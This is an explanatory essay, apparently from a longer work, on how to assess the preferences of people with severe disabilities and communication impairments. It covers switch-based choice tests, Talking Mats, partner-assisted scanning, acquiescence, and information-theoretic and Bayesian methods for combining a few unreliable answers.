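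A longer response to music than to a fan suggests a preference, but the student never had to choose between them. Saunders and Saunders offered a choice with only one switch. If the options are music and vibration, the music plays while the person holds the switch down, and vibration replaces it when they let go. After six sessions the researchers swap the two, so that letting go brings the music.

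The swap separates a preference from a habit. If someone holds the switch down for a fraction p of every session, regardless of what the switch does, the music plays for p of the time before the swap and 1 − p afterwards. The average is one half, whatever the value of p. A person can keep the music on for most of the time in both blocks only if they change how much they press after the swap.

Four of the six adults in the study showed a clear preference in at least one pair of options. When one blind man could choose between vibration and music, he kept vibration on 96% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers swapped the switch's two functions every day, and only two of ten people showed clear preferences. The researchers suspected that those participants had to relearn the switch each day.

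The other two adults stayed near 50%. One tended to press and the other tended not to, whatever the switch controlled. They may have liked everything equally, been distracted by a noisy room, or lost track of what the switch did.

This method requires a lot of patience. The full sequence took 66 sessions of 20 minutes, or 22 hours over four or five months, not counting practice, and produced a ranking of three types of stimulation. Someone who can reach for objects could choose between three of them, in every possible pair, in about two minutes.

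The results are also hard to interpret, because the switch stops one thing as it starts another. When the blind man's switch controlled only music, he had it on 3% of the time. When it switched between music and a device that blew a scent at him, he kept the music on 99% of the time. He may have wanted the music, or he may have wanted the smell to stop. An extra test could leave the scent running until he pressed the switch. If he kept pressing, he would very probably dislike the scent. Saunders and Saunders hope that their method will spare people from unpleasant stimulation that they cannot escape, which seems to me its most valuable use.

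### Errors that affect people who can reach

Some people nearly always take the item on the same side. Counterbalancing reveals this habit, but not what the person likes. Bourret, Iwata and colleagues (2012), in *Elimination Opposition-Biased Responding in Individuals with Autism and Intellectual Disabilities*, tried to remove the habit in five people. They ran practice trials that paired an item with one they already knew to be worse, so reaching to the usual side sometimes brought the worse item. This worked for three people. The other two kept to their side even when unbiased choices earned them more, and stopped only when the researchers repeated every trial they got wrong.

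This remedy requires a pair of items whose order of preference is already known, perhaps from testing items one at a time. It also teaches the person that there is a right answer, so it would be sensible to leave the practice items out of the real test.

A false positive is an item that a person approaches but won't work for. Ivancic and Bailey found false positives in three people, including one from the more mobile group. A reinforcer assessment is the standard way to catch them, but it can miss things that people do want if the work is too hard. Spevack and colleagues describe an earlier study of two children with minimal movement, in which favourite activities increased looking but not switch pressing. This is a reason to test with an action the person finds easy. Saunders and Saunders accept that effort may be the problem, but they still want people to practise active movements because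 people will need those movements to communicate.

People also get tired of things they like, which behaviour analysts call satiation. *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* (Dawson, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a 13-year-old boy, called Gerard in the paper, who could earn items by looking at a card. On average he looked about once a minute for a frisbee, nearly as often as for a string of beads, but his responses for the frisbee declined over the sessions while those for the beads did not. An assessor who ran only one session could easily have missed this. Assessors can spread the test over several short sessions and avoid offering something the person has just had a lot of. Satiation can also be useful, as when Bigwood and colleagues relied on it by letting Anna talk before her test.

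Bigwood and colleagues gave each resident 30 seconds with every item at the start of every session to keep unfamiliar items from scoring low. A puzzle became one of Dorothy's favourites, although neither she nor her carers had mentioned puzzles when the researchers asked what she liked. But 30 seconds is very short for some activities, and the researchers admit it may not be enough to find a word in a word search. Switches take longer to get used to. In Saunders and Saunders' study, participants needed up to nine sessions to reach at least four unprompted presses in a session.

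Including food in a test can also hide a person's interest in leisure items. In *Displacement of Leisure Reinforcers by Food During Preference Assessments*, DeLeon and colleagues (1997) had 14 people rank foods and leisure items separately, then combined the top choices in one test. For 12 of them, food pushed the leisure items down the ranking. Yet when the researchers let two participants earn a leisure item, both worked for it. Food may rank higher partly because people get so little time with each item. Half a minute is enough to eat a biscuit but barely enough to start a film. Clark, Call and colleagues set out to test this explanation in *Effects of Magnitude on the Displacement of Leisure Items by Edible Items*.

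Ranking food and leisure items separately avoids most of this. A carer planning Tom's afternoon rarely needs to know whether he prefers crisps to music, because he can have both.

### How long a result lasts

Even a carefully run test shows only what someone liked at the time. *A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes* (2021) combined 20 studies that tested people at least twice. Preferences were most stable when the tests were 8 to 30 days apart and when assessors offered items in pairs.

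Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy*, tested the preferences of four people with developmental disabilities every month for a year, presenting the options in pairs. They used the same kind of rank correlation as the Winnipeg study.

| Type of item | Average correlation from one month to the next | Correlation between the first test and the last, 12 months later |
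|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Leisure items | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Social interaction | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Some of this instability is measurement error. A person who was distracted during one test will produce a different ranking even if their tastes haven't changed. But error should be about as large after a month as after a year, so the drop from 0.66 to 0.19 for leisure items probably reflects real changes in what people liked. The social rankings differed a good deal even from month to month, which suggests that a single test of social preferences is not very informative.

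Four people are too few to set an exact schedule for retesting, but a year-old list of someone's favourite activities is poor evidence of what to offer them today. An AI system that stores such a list should give old results less weight and arrange new tests. Food preferences seem to need retesting less often.

### What testing costs the person

More testing means more sessions in which the assessor repeatedly takes items away. Tung and colleagues saw more problem behaviour in the formats that produce the most stable rankings, so an assessor may have to accept a rougher ranking from free access to keep the session calmer.

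Repetition can also be confusing. Bigwood and colleagues quote a person with dementia from an earlier study who asked, "Why are you asking me again? I thought I just did this."

Gerard's case was much more serious. He was autistic and had a visual impairment and low muscle tone. He hit his own head so often that he wore wrist restraints almost constantly, even in his sleep. During the reinforcer assessment, therapists stayed within arm's reach and blocked his blows. When he sat at a table with free access to all the items, he hit himself or tried to about 1.15 times a minute. When he had to earn the items by looking at the card, the rate rose to between 1.67 and 10.06 times a minute, depending on the item.

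The assessment was a success by the usual measure, since Gerard looked at the card 1.20 times a minute when this earned him music and 0.35 times a minute when he didn't have to earn anything. Software that counted only how often he looked would have recommended music at the table, and would have missed that he injured himself more when he was earning rewards there.

It isn't clear what upset him, because earning an item meant both doing a task and losing the item after 30 seconds. When Dawson and colleagues moved him to an inflatable chair, which he liked, and tested only music, beads and ear squeezes, his self-injury stayed between 0.47 and 2.1 times a minute. By then the therapists had also tried out safer ways for him to restrain his own hands, so the chair may not explain all the improvement. When they later asked him to touch a card, a new skill for him, the rate rose again, to as much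 as 7.11 times a minute.

Gerard could stop a session by asking for a break, using an eye-tracking speech device or an approximate word. The therapists treated any such request as a withdrawal of assent, so they paused at once and let him go back to his favourite inflatable furniture. Assent is a person's observable willingness to take part or continue, whether or not they can give legal consent.

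Gerard could also object without asking. In one assessment, his self-injury was more than 80% lower when he wore a swim cap, so the therapists made the cap part of his treatment. He kept rubbing it off against his shoulder or the wall, and they eventually stopped using it. His self-injury in the bathroom sessions rose briefly, then fell back to a low level.

### Fitting the test to the person

Before they began, Bigwood and colleagues asked carers how each of the four residents showed distress, so that they could recognise when someone was objecting. They planned to end a session if they saw any of those signs, but they never saw one. At the start of each session they explained what they were going to do and looked for a yes or a nod. They also told the residents that they didn't have to touch anything and could stop at any time.

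The researchers ran four standard sessions with each person to see what went wrong, then alternated between standard and adapted sessions in random order. In the adapted sessions, Nina, who was lonely, got a minute of conversation whenever she started one. She frowned, grimaced or showed other signs of unhappiness 0.2 to 1 times a minute in the standard sessions and 0 to 0.2 times a minute in the adapted ones. Staff thought that Luka, who was 80, often took part in activities to please people. In his adapted sessions, the researchers told him that the items weren't theirs and asked him to explain each choice. He seemed happier, but they suspected that he liked discussing the items more than using them. They note that they could have checked this by leaving him alone with what he had chosen.

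All four residents showed more signs of happiness in the adapted sessions, but only Anna's results changed substantially. The adaptations were probably still worthwhile, because preferences change over time and assessors need people who are willing to be tested again. However, the signs of emotion were infrequent, and the researchers chose the adaptations by clinical judgement, so another team might have chosen different ones.

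These residents could all consent to the study themselves. Telling someone they can stop is useless if they don't understand the words. For a person like Suzan, being able to stop depends on an assessor who recognizes her signs of discomfort and puts the item away.

### Decisions that no one can hold out on a tray

All these methods need options that a person can try within minutes and give back, such as music, snacks, toys, massage and some kinds of company. They are less suited to deciding where to live. A man could spend a weekend at each of two homes, but that would mostly show how he reacts to a new place, and the people he liked there might have moved out a year later. Test results can still help with the decision. If he consistently chooses quiet rooms and one familiar carer, that is a reason to avoid a large, noisy home, but somebody else has to draw that conclusion for him.

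His preference about surgery is even harder to test, because he can't try the surgery first or undo it, and the pain comes before the benefit. If he pulls his arm away from the needle, he clearly dislikes the needle, but he may not know that the operation would let him eat without pain.

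## What does communication practice teach about asking and checking?

A carer can use words or pictures to ask where someone wants to live, a choice that can't be offered as two objects to reach for. Nurses, speech and language therapists and other AAC practitioners have developed ways of asking people who can barely move or whose answers are hard to trust. Most of these methods need a communication partner, who asks the questions, watches for the reply and says it aloud. The person being asked must also understand at least a little language, so these methods can't replace preference assessments for a child like Suzan.

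### Getting a yes and a no

The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *Communication boards for nonverbal or nonspeaking patients* (2025) is a set of picture boards for hospital patients, with instructions for staff whose patients find it hard to point. Staff first help the patient put on their glasses and hearing aids, and check that patient and staff can see each other clearly. They then agree with the patient on a sign for yes, such as a slow blink, and another for no, such as two blinks. Before relying on these signs, they test them with a few basic questions about who the patient is.

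The right answer to some of these questions has to be no. A woman called Mary who blinks yes to everything would pass "Is your name Mary?" but fail "Is your name Ruth?" The test also needs more than one or two questions. Someone who blinks at random has an even chance of getting each one right, and would pass a four-question test one time in 16 and a six-question test one time in 64.

Even a perfect score only shows that the signs work for easy, familiar questions. Mary might know her own name and still not follow a question about a feeding tube.

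### One exchange, step by step

Once the signs work, the partner can offer a whole board of messages by pointing to one part of it at a time, which practitioners call partner-assisted scanning. Suppose Mary is on a ventilator and the sun is in her eyes. From a board of general topics she has already chosen "Adjust my...", which leads to these options:

| Row | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bed head up, bed head down, bed foot up, bed foot down |
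| 2 | Chair, pillow, lights, air conditioning |
| 3 | Door, curtains, call light, quiet |
| 4 | I will spell, not on this board |

Following the Ohio State instructions, the nurse would do this:

1. Hold the board a foot or two from Mary's face and ask her to find her message.
2. Point to the first row and ask if it is there. Mary blinks twice for no.
3. Ask about the second row. Mary doesn't respond, so the nurse moves on.
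4. Ask about the third row. Mary blinks slowly for yes.
5. Point to the items in that row one by one. Mary blinks twice at the door and slowly at the curtains.
6. Say the choice aloud and ask if it is right. Mary blinks slowly again.

The nurse worked out that Mary meant the curtains in five questions and used a sixth to confirm. If she had gone through the board item by item, she would have reached the curtains on the tenth question. She still doesn't know whether Mary wants them open or closed, although the sun on the pillow is a good clue.

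The instructions treat silence as a no, which keeps the exchange moving but can cause errors. If Mary needs eight seconds to blink and the nurse waits for five, her yes to the second row will arrive while the nurse is pointing to the third. Reading the choice back gives Mary a chance to correct the mistake. It doesn't help if she says yes to everything, because she will confirm the wrong choice too.

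If the board overwhelms the patient, the nurse can fold it or cover some of the pictures with sticky notes. Staff write down what worked. If nothing did, they try again later. According to the instructions, a patient who can't use the board now may be able to use it later that day or week.

### The options shape the answer

Many of the Ohio State boards include "I will spell" and "Not on this board". Suppose Mary is worried about her dog. Without those two options, she could only say no to every row, and the nurse might conclude that she didn't want anything. If she can choose "Not on this board", the nurse knows to keep looking. If Mary can't spell, the nurse can narrow down the topic by asking whether it is a person, a place or something that hurts.

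"I don't know" and "stop" matter for the same reason. Without "I don't know", a person who has no opinion has to invent one. "Stop" would be better as a separate movement that works at any point, like Gerard's requests for a break. If it is in the last row of a board, a tired person has to refuse everything else to reach it.

Someone else usually decides what goes on a communication board. Brewster's *Putting words into their mouths?* (2004) makes this point about many AAC techniques, and it also applies to apps. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, interviewed 12 autistic adults who use AAC. Apps with picture buttons only offer words that someone has programmed in advance, and all 12 wanted to be able to type at least occasionally. However, two of them found typing more taxing, though faster, and another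 liked symbols because "there's less pressure for me to find the correct words."

The wording of a question matters as much as the options. People with cognitive disabilities often struggle with negatives, abstract ideas and questions about time or frequency, and *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research in which more demanding questions produced more biased answers. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* (Hollomotz, 2018) describes interviews with 29 people in the north of England with mild to moderate intellectual disability and at least some speech. In the pilot, nobody answered "What do others like about you?" One woman talked about her father bullying her as if it were still happening. The interviewer suggested events to date it by, and eventually worked out that it had happened while she was at school,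 at least ten years earlier.

Another woman told Hollomotz that residents of her home weren't allowed in the kitchen. When asked if she would like to go in, she answered with a loud no. When asked why not, she explained that you mustn't get told off by the staff. Her no was probably sincere, but it was at least as much about being told off as about the kitchen. A better question might have been whether she would like to cook if the staff were happy for her to do it.

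### When people say yes to everything

In the early 1980s, Sigelman and colleagues were among the first researchers to interview people with intellectual disabilities about their own lives. They found many of the answers unreliable and, according to Hollomotz, attributed this to the people answering. Their explanation was acquiescence, which *Questioning the answer* sums up as "if in doubt, say yes". The standard view became that people with intellectual disabilities generally tend to agree.

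An interviewer can check for acquiescence by asking opposite questions. If a man says yes when asked whether his room is too hot and, a few minutes later, yes when asked whether it is too cold, at least one answer is unreliable. Offering him two options avoids a yes-or-no answer, but he may just repeat the last one he heard. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a review of questionnaires, lists this recency bias alongside acquiescence and its opposite, saying no to everything. As with objects, the interviewer can detect the habit by counterbalancing the order, asking "juice or water?" and later "water or juice?"

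Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, argued that interviewers caused much of the apparent acquiescence. They studied interviewers giving a quality-of-life questionnaire to people with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities. The interviewers reworded questions and kept pressing for answers that fit the form. In ordinary conversation, being asked the same thing twice suggests that your first answer was wrong, so a person might sensibly change it, and the change then looks like a contradiction in the written record. Some of the people interviewed also resisted the pressure and kept their original answers, which is hard to explain if they were simply eager to please.

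This is good evidence that interviewers can produce inconsistent answers. It can't show how much of the yes-saying in other studies came from the interviewers, because a close reading of conversations doesn't measure how often something happens. Some people probably do say yes when they are lost. But it is much easier for an interviewer to change the question than to change the person, so it makes sense to suspect the question first.

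Everyday choices can go wrong in the same way. In *Offering choices to people with intellectual disabilities*, Antaki, Finlay and colleagues (2008) studied video recordings of staff in British residential homes, who were under pressure to get clear decisions from residents. Sometimes the staff's efforts to get a clear decision led to an unclear one.

### Talking Mats

Talking Mats, which Murphy first described in 1998, replaces a string of yes/no questions with sorting pictures. The partner puts a picture of the topic, such as "activities", on a textured mat. A scale of two to five symbols, usually happy, not sure and unhappy, runs along the top. The partner hands over one picture of an option at a time and asks an open question such as "How do you feel about reading?" The person puts the picture under one of the symbols or shows the partner where it should go. At the end they go over the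 whole mat together, and the person can still move the pictures.

The layout keeps the question in view while a person thinks, so they have less to remember, and it makes an opinion easy to correct. Murphy, Gray and Cox (2007), in *Communication and dementia*, suggest that people with early dementia could use it to weigh up a hard decision, such as whether to give up driving. A choice of home could likewise be split into pictures for a garden, a private bathroom and living near a daughter. Murphy, Gray and Cox didn't test decisions like these.

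Researchers interviewed 31 people with dementia about their activities, relationships, surroundings and themselves. Each person had a Talking Mats interview, a structured conversation about the same options without pictures, and an ordinary conversation. Half had the Talking Mats interview first. Three raters then scored video excerpts from 0 to 4 on each of four things: whether the person understood the topic, was engaged and kept to the subject, and whether the researcher understood their views. The researchers counted a total of 12 out of 16 as effective communication.

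| Stage of dementia | People | Result with Talking Mats | Result in conversation | People who largely decided where the pictures went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | Effective | Effective | All 10 |
| Moderate | 11 | Effective, average 14.5 | Below 12 | 6 |
| Late | 10 | Below 12, average 10.5 | Lower still | 1 |

The people with moderate dementia benefited most. In the late group, scores ranged from 5.3 to 14.9, so the average is a poor guide to what any one person could do. When people couldn't place the pictures, the researcher placed them based on what the person said and how they behaved. Completed mats should be interpreted with caution, because they look the same whoever did the sorting, and in the late group that was mostly the researcher (last column).

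The scores are fairly weak evidence. The raters could see which method they were watching, one of them had done the fieldwork, and they agreed on only 54% of scores before discussion and 92% after. A person can also be engaged and on topic while the researcher records the wrong opinion. To check the content, Murphy and colleagues compared what people said about their activities with what staff said about those activities. The two matched more often with Talking Mats than in structured conversation, but nobody checked whether the staff were right.

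Pictures cause misunderstandings of their own. In the pilot study, one woman enjoyed going on trips with her support worker but wouldn't put "trips" under the happy face because she thought the road in the picture was a snake. But a picture can also help someone give a useful answer to a badly chosen question. A woman with late-stage dementia and very poor hearing got a card that showed both a television and a radio. When the researcher asked about television, she replied that she wasn't keen on the radio.

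*The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability* (Murphy and Cameron, 2008) compared the mats with the usual communication methods of 48 people at four levels of comprehension. Thirty of them used the mats effectively, and those who understood more language were more likely to do so. So Talking Mats also depends on comprehension, even if less than an interview does.

The review *Using Talking Mats to support conversations with communication vulnerable people* (Stans, Dalemans and colleagues, 2019) found 12 empirical studies, with 4 to 48 participants each. Almost all the measured results favoured Talking Mats. But none of the studies was a randomised trial, and researchers involved with the company behind the method carried out six of them. No one has tested which skills a person needs to use Talking Mats.

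In one study in the review, young people with learning disabilities sorted the same photographs of activities twice and put 92% of them in the same place both times. That is encouraging, but someone who puts every photograph under the happy face would score 100%. A partner could check for this by including a few things the person is known to dislike, or by swapping the two ends of the scale the second time.

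The mats also take time. In a study of people with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease, conversations averaged 28 minutes with the mats, 15 when structured, and under 4 when unstructured. Staff on a busy ward may not have 28 minutes. But the shorter conversations may have been short because people couldn't say much, and some people seem to value the longer ones. Oliver, Murphy and Cox (2010) found that people with dementia and their family carers felt more involved in discussions about daily life when they used Talking Mats.

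### Dictionaries of one person's signals

Someone who can't use a board or a mat may still have movements that mean something to the people who know them. A communication dictionary records these movements, usually in three columns: what the person does, what we think it means, and what we should do about it.

Emma Elko, who has a visual impairment caused by brain damage and uses a powered wheelchair, has her own movement for "I want". Her family understands it, but strangers generally don't. She has a very different movement for excitement, which strangers may mistake for distress. *Consideration of artificial intelligence applications for interpreting communicative movements* (Wilkinson, Sowers and colleagues, 2025) describes both movements, and Emma advised on the project. With a dictionary of her movements, a new carer could learn on the first morning that Emma is enjoying herself and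 doesn't need calming down.

Emma can also use a speech device, so she can correct a bad entry, but many people can't. For them, the second column is a guess by whoever filled it in, and the guess can become self-fulfilling. If the dictionary gives a man's groan as "wants to lie down", staff will put him to bed whenever he groans, and his being in bed will look like confirmation. It helps to write down who made each entry, when, and what happened just before and after the movement. Two carers can also fill in the page separately and compare their answers.

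A movement often doesn't have a complete meaning until someone responds to it. A woman looks towards the door, a carer asks if she wants to go out and fetches her coat, and the woman smiles or pushes the coat away. Both have contributed to the message, and her reaction to the coat may be better evidence of what she wants than the look. For *How adults with a profound intellectual disability engage others in interaction* (2016), Antaki, Crompton and colleagues watched videos of everyday life in a residential home and found very few occasions when residents started an exchange. Each time, the other person had difficulty working out how to respond. In one type of case, the resident gave almost no clue to what they wanted.

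All conversation relies to some extent on people working out meaning together like this. It becomes a problem when one person supplies nearly all of the meaning. For example, if the carer guesses that the woman wants a walk, gets no reaction and takes her out anyway, the carer alone has chosen the walk.

### Should we assume that people understand?

Presuming competence means assuming that a person understands until there is good reason to think otherwise. Autism Spectrum News' *Advancing the Rights-Based Inclusion of People Who Need and Use AAC* (2026), a guide from the US group CommunicationFIRST, lists this as a principle. As an example of the alternative, the guide recalls that fifty years ago the United States routinely sent people who couldn't rely on speech to institutions, where few could make even basic choices. According to Murphy and colleagues, British law similarly presumes that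 people have the mental capacity to make decisions unless someone proves otherwise, and recognises that people with limited capacity can probably still make everyday decisions about their care.

The best argument for this is that underestimating someone is hard to undo. If staff decide that a man doesn't understand, they stop asking him things, so he has no chance to prove them wrong. Their judgement may also be unreliable. In the dementia study, a service manager said one participant was in the early stage, while the organiser at the same day centre considered the same person one of the most advanced cases she had ever dealt with.

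Partners may start to treat the assumption as evidence. A partner who is certain that someone understands can read a yes into any glance and blame each failed test on tiredness or a bad communication board. Sometimes the partner will be right. But if they count every success and dismiss every failure, nothing could show that the person doesn't understand. That person might then spend years being asked questions they can't follow, while other people's choices are recorded as theirs. In facilitated communication, where a helper supports a person's hand or arm as they type, the helper can write the whole message without realising it.

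I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Under the presumption, we talk to people directly, explain what is happening and keep offering them ways to answer. That is a good way to treat them, but the presumption is a bad rule for deciding what they have said. A doctor can explain an operation to a patient as if he understood every word, and still not take his blink as consent until she has checked what his blinks mean.

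### What a conversational AI system would have to do

A system that asks questions aloud or on a screen could take over some of the partner's work. Before it asks any real questions, a carer would have to give it the user's signs for yes and no and a few test questions with known answers. The system should repeat the test often, because someone who blinks clearly after breakfast may be exhausted by the evening.

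An AI system would have to ask one thing at a time and wait for as long as that user normally takes. It should also record silence as a missing answer, not as a no. Otherwise, if a user napped through a few weeks of afternoon questions about pillows, it would wrongly conclude that they firmly dislike pillows.

A language model can make up new options for every question, which gives it more influence over the answer than a nurse with a printed board has. The system should therefore include "something else" and "I don't know" in each set, vary the order of the options, and keep "stop" available throughout. It also needs to save the options it offered, because a record that someone chose the radio means little unless we know whether the alternative was silence or the noise of a drill outside.

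Rapley and Antaki's interviews suggest that the system shouldn't repeat a question just because the answer was unexpected. The user may take the repetition as a correction and change their answer. If the system rechecked only unexpected answers, its record of the user would drift towards its own predictions over time. It can avoid this by checking expected and unexpected answers equally often.

A tablet version of Talking Mats could record who placed each picture, which a photograph of the finished mat can't show. A system that uses a communication dictionary should keep the name and date on every entry. When it detects a movement that isn't in the dictionary, it should ask someone who knows the person instead of picking the nearest match.

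To presume competence, the system would speak to the user rather than to the carer next to them, and would not switch to baby talk because of a diagnosis in the file. How far it acts on an answer should still depend on how the user did on the test questions. If the user did poorly on them, a yes is enough to put some music on, but not to cancel a visit from the user's daughter.

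## How much can be learned from a few unreliable answers?

Many people with severe disabilities can give only a few answers a day, and some of those answers will be wrong. Information theory measures how much can be learned from such answers, and probability theory shows how to combine them.

### What one answer is worth

Information is measured in bits. A perfectly reliable answer to a yes/no question carries one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so two bits pick out one option from four and three pick out one from eight.

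An answer that may be wrong carries less. If a person answers correctly with probability p, whichever answer is the true one, the answer carries at most this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no answer carries 0.53 bits of information at 90% accuracy, 0.28 at 80% and 0.12 at 70%. At 50% it carries none, because the answers are no better than chance. Suppose a therapist moves a switch to a stronger finger and the person's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Each answer then carries more than twice as much information, so moving the switch provides more information than asking twice as many questions at the old accuracy.

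Someone who answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 90% of the time also provides 0.53 bits per answer, as long as whoever is asking knows that the answers are usually reversed.

Six items, like the ones in Tom's test, can be ranked in 720 different orders, and identifying the right one takes about 9.5 bits of information. That requires at least 18 answers at 90% accuracy, 35 answers at 80%, or 80 answers at 70%. If a child like Suzan could make ten choices a session at 70% accuracy, a full ranking would take at least eight sessions, which could mean months of testing. Looking for her favourite, or for anything she dislikes, would be more realistic.

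Offering more options can help. With N options and accuracy P, the standard formula for the information in one selection is

log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (N − 1))

Four options at 80% accuracy carry about 0.96 bits, more than three times as much as a yes/no question at the same accuracy. But four options are harder to compare, and if accuracy falls to 50%, they carry only 0.21 bits, less than the yes/no question at 80%. Dividing the bits per selection by the time each selection takes gives an information rate. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses this formula to calculate its system's maximum rate. With ten targets, four seconds per selection and no errors, the limit is 0.83 bits a second. A person who needs 20 seconds for each yes or no, at 80% accuracy, provides about 0.014 bits a second.

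The formula assumes that wrong selections are spread evenly over the other options, which is often untrue. Some brain-computer interfaces flash the rows and columns of a grid of letters and detect the brain's response when the intended letter flashes. *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* points out that errors tend to land in neighbouring rows and columns, so the formula isn't valid for these systems. Measuring the real pattern of errors would take a lot of data. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) points out that a grid of 36 options has 1,296 combinations of intended and actual selection. The studies of such grids it reviewed measured performance from an average of 30 selections.

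Even an accuracy figure from a short test is uncertain. If someone gets eight out of ten test questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Each answer might therefore carry between almost no information and 0.8 bits.

### Adding up the answers

Bayes' rule shows how far an answer should change a belief. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

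posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of this answer if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of this answer if it is false)

Suppose Ines communicates by blinking, and her carer has no idea whether she wants the window open, so the odds that she does start at 1 to 1. Ines answers correctly 80% of the time, so she says yes with probability 0.8 if she wants it open and 0.2 if she doesn't. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four. One yes makes them 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.80), two make them 16 to 1 (0.94), and three make them 64 to 1 (0.985). A no divides the odds by four, so a yes followed by a no returns them to 1 to 1.

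| Accuracy | Bits per answer | After one yes | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

If someone answers a simple question correctly only 70% of the time, three answers that agree are still quite good evidence of the right answer.

The prior matters most when answers are scarce. If the carer had been 90% sure that Ines hates draughts, the odds that she wants the window open would have started at 1 to 9. One yes would have raised the probability to only 31%, and a second to 64%. That is sensible if the carer is right, but if not, Ines needs to give an extra answer to make up for the carer's mistake, and she may not have the energy for it.

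### Making the same mistake every time

The table assumes that errors are independent, like separate rolls of a die. In practice, people often repeat a mistake for the same reason. Some people always reach to one side, for example, and asking again does not correct this.

Suppose an assessor offers a woman items A and B. The assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that she always takes the item on her left. Otherwise, she takes her preferred item 90% of the time. Before the test, the assessor thinks she is equally likely to prefer A or B.

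The assessor puts A on the left three times, and she takes it each time. If she prefers A, the probability of this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 0.84. If she prefers B, it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1³, or about 0.40. The probability that she prefers A is therefore 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.40), or only about 0.68.

| What happened | Probability that she prefers A | Probability that she always goes left |
|---|---|---|
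| A on the left once, took A | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| A on the left three times, took A each time | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| A on the left ten times, took A each time | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| A once on each side, took A both times | 0.99 | 0 |
| A once on each side, took the left item both times | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Choosing A ten times out of ten is weaker evidence of a preference for A than choosing it three times out of three. A woman who picked the option she preferred 90% of the time would have about a two-in-three chance of slipping at least once in ten trials, so a perfect run mostly suggests a habit.

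Software that ignores the habit would be far too confident that the woman prefers A. Averaged over both possibilities, she picks her favourite 74% of the time. A program that used that figure and treated the ten choices as independent would put the odds that she prefers A at about 35,000 to 1, when the correct odds are about 3 to 2.

Swapping the items' sides for the second trial solves the problem. Someone who always goes left can't take A from both sides, so if the woman does, the probability that she prefers A rises to 0.99. If she takes the left-hand item both times, the assessor has learned nothing about which item she prefers, but has good reason to suspect a habit and can try something else, such as showing the items one at a time. The first trial provides 0.22 bits of information about her preference. A second trial raises the total to 0.29 bits if A stays on the left, or 0.45 if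 the sides are swapped.

These figures depend on the habit being absolute. If a person with the habit goes left only 95% of the time, taking A from both sides gives 0.95 instead of 0.99, which is still far better than ten trials on one side.

The same reasoning applies to people who say yes to everything, and to a carer who always reads a groan as a request for bed. Asking the same question three times in one afternoon, when the person is tired, may provide little more information than asking it once. It is better to vary whatever might be causing the error, such as the side on which each option is presented, the wording, the time of day or the person who interprets the response.

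### Choosing the next question

If someone can answer only a few questions, a system should ask the ones likely to be most informative. Researchers call this active learning or active querying. For each of several possible questions, the system works out how each possible answer would change its estimate of the person's preferences. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most on average.

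Asking whichever question has the least predictable answer can lead to questions that people can only guess at. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast someone wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres a second. A robot that tries to split the possibilities in half may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second. Nobody can tell these apart, so the answer would be a guess. The paper also proves that one popular way of choosing questions gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

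Their remedy is to subtract the person's own uncertainty:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the preference were known

Suppose Tom's carers could ask him to choose between music and hand cream, between two nearly identical recordings of one song, or between a massage and a trip to the garden. They are 95% sure that he prefers music to the cream, but have no idea about the other two pairs. His answers are 90% accurate when he can tell the options apart.

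| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if they knew his preference | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music or hand cream? | 0.58 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.12 bits |
| One recording or the other? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Massage or garden? | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The massage and the garden make the best question because the carers don't know what Tom will choose, but Tom probably does.

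Bıyık and colleagues tried both ways of choosing questions on 15 people in computer simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. The questions that took their uncertainty into account were easier for them to answer. In the simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions. Another reason to include an "about equal" option is that it reduced wrong answers in tests with simulated users.

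The method's accuracy depends on its model of how a person answers. Bıyık and colleagues used essentially the same formula as many reward models, which assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The formula doesn't account for a habit of reaching left. If a programmer adds that possibility to the model, the system has a reason to swap the sides, because a swapped trial is more informative. Otherwise, it may keep offering A on the left and become more and more confident that the person prefers A.

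Language models can now do much of this work in conversation. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model generates a range of hypotheses about the user and several possible questions. It then estimates how someone would answer under each hypothesis and asks the most informative question. In games of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask questions.

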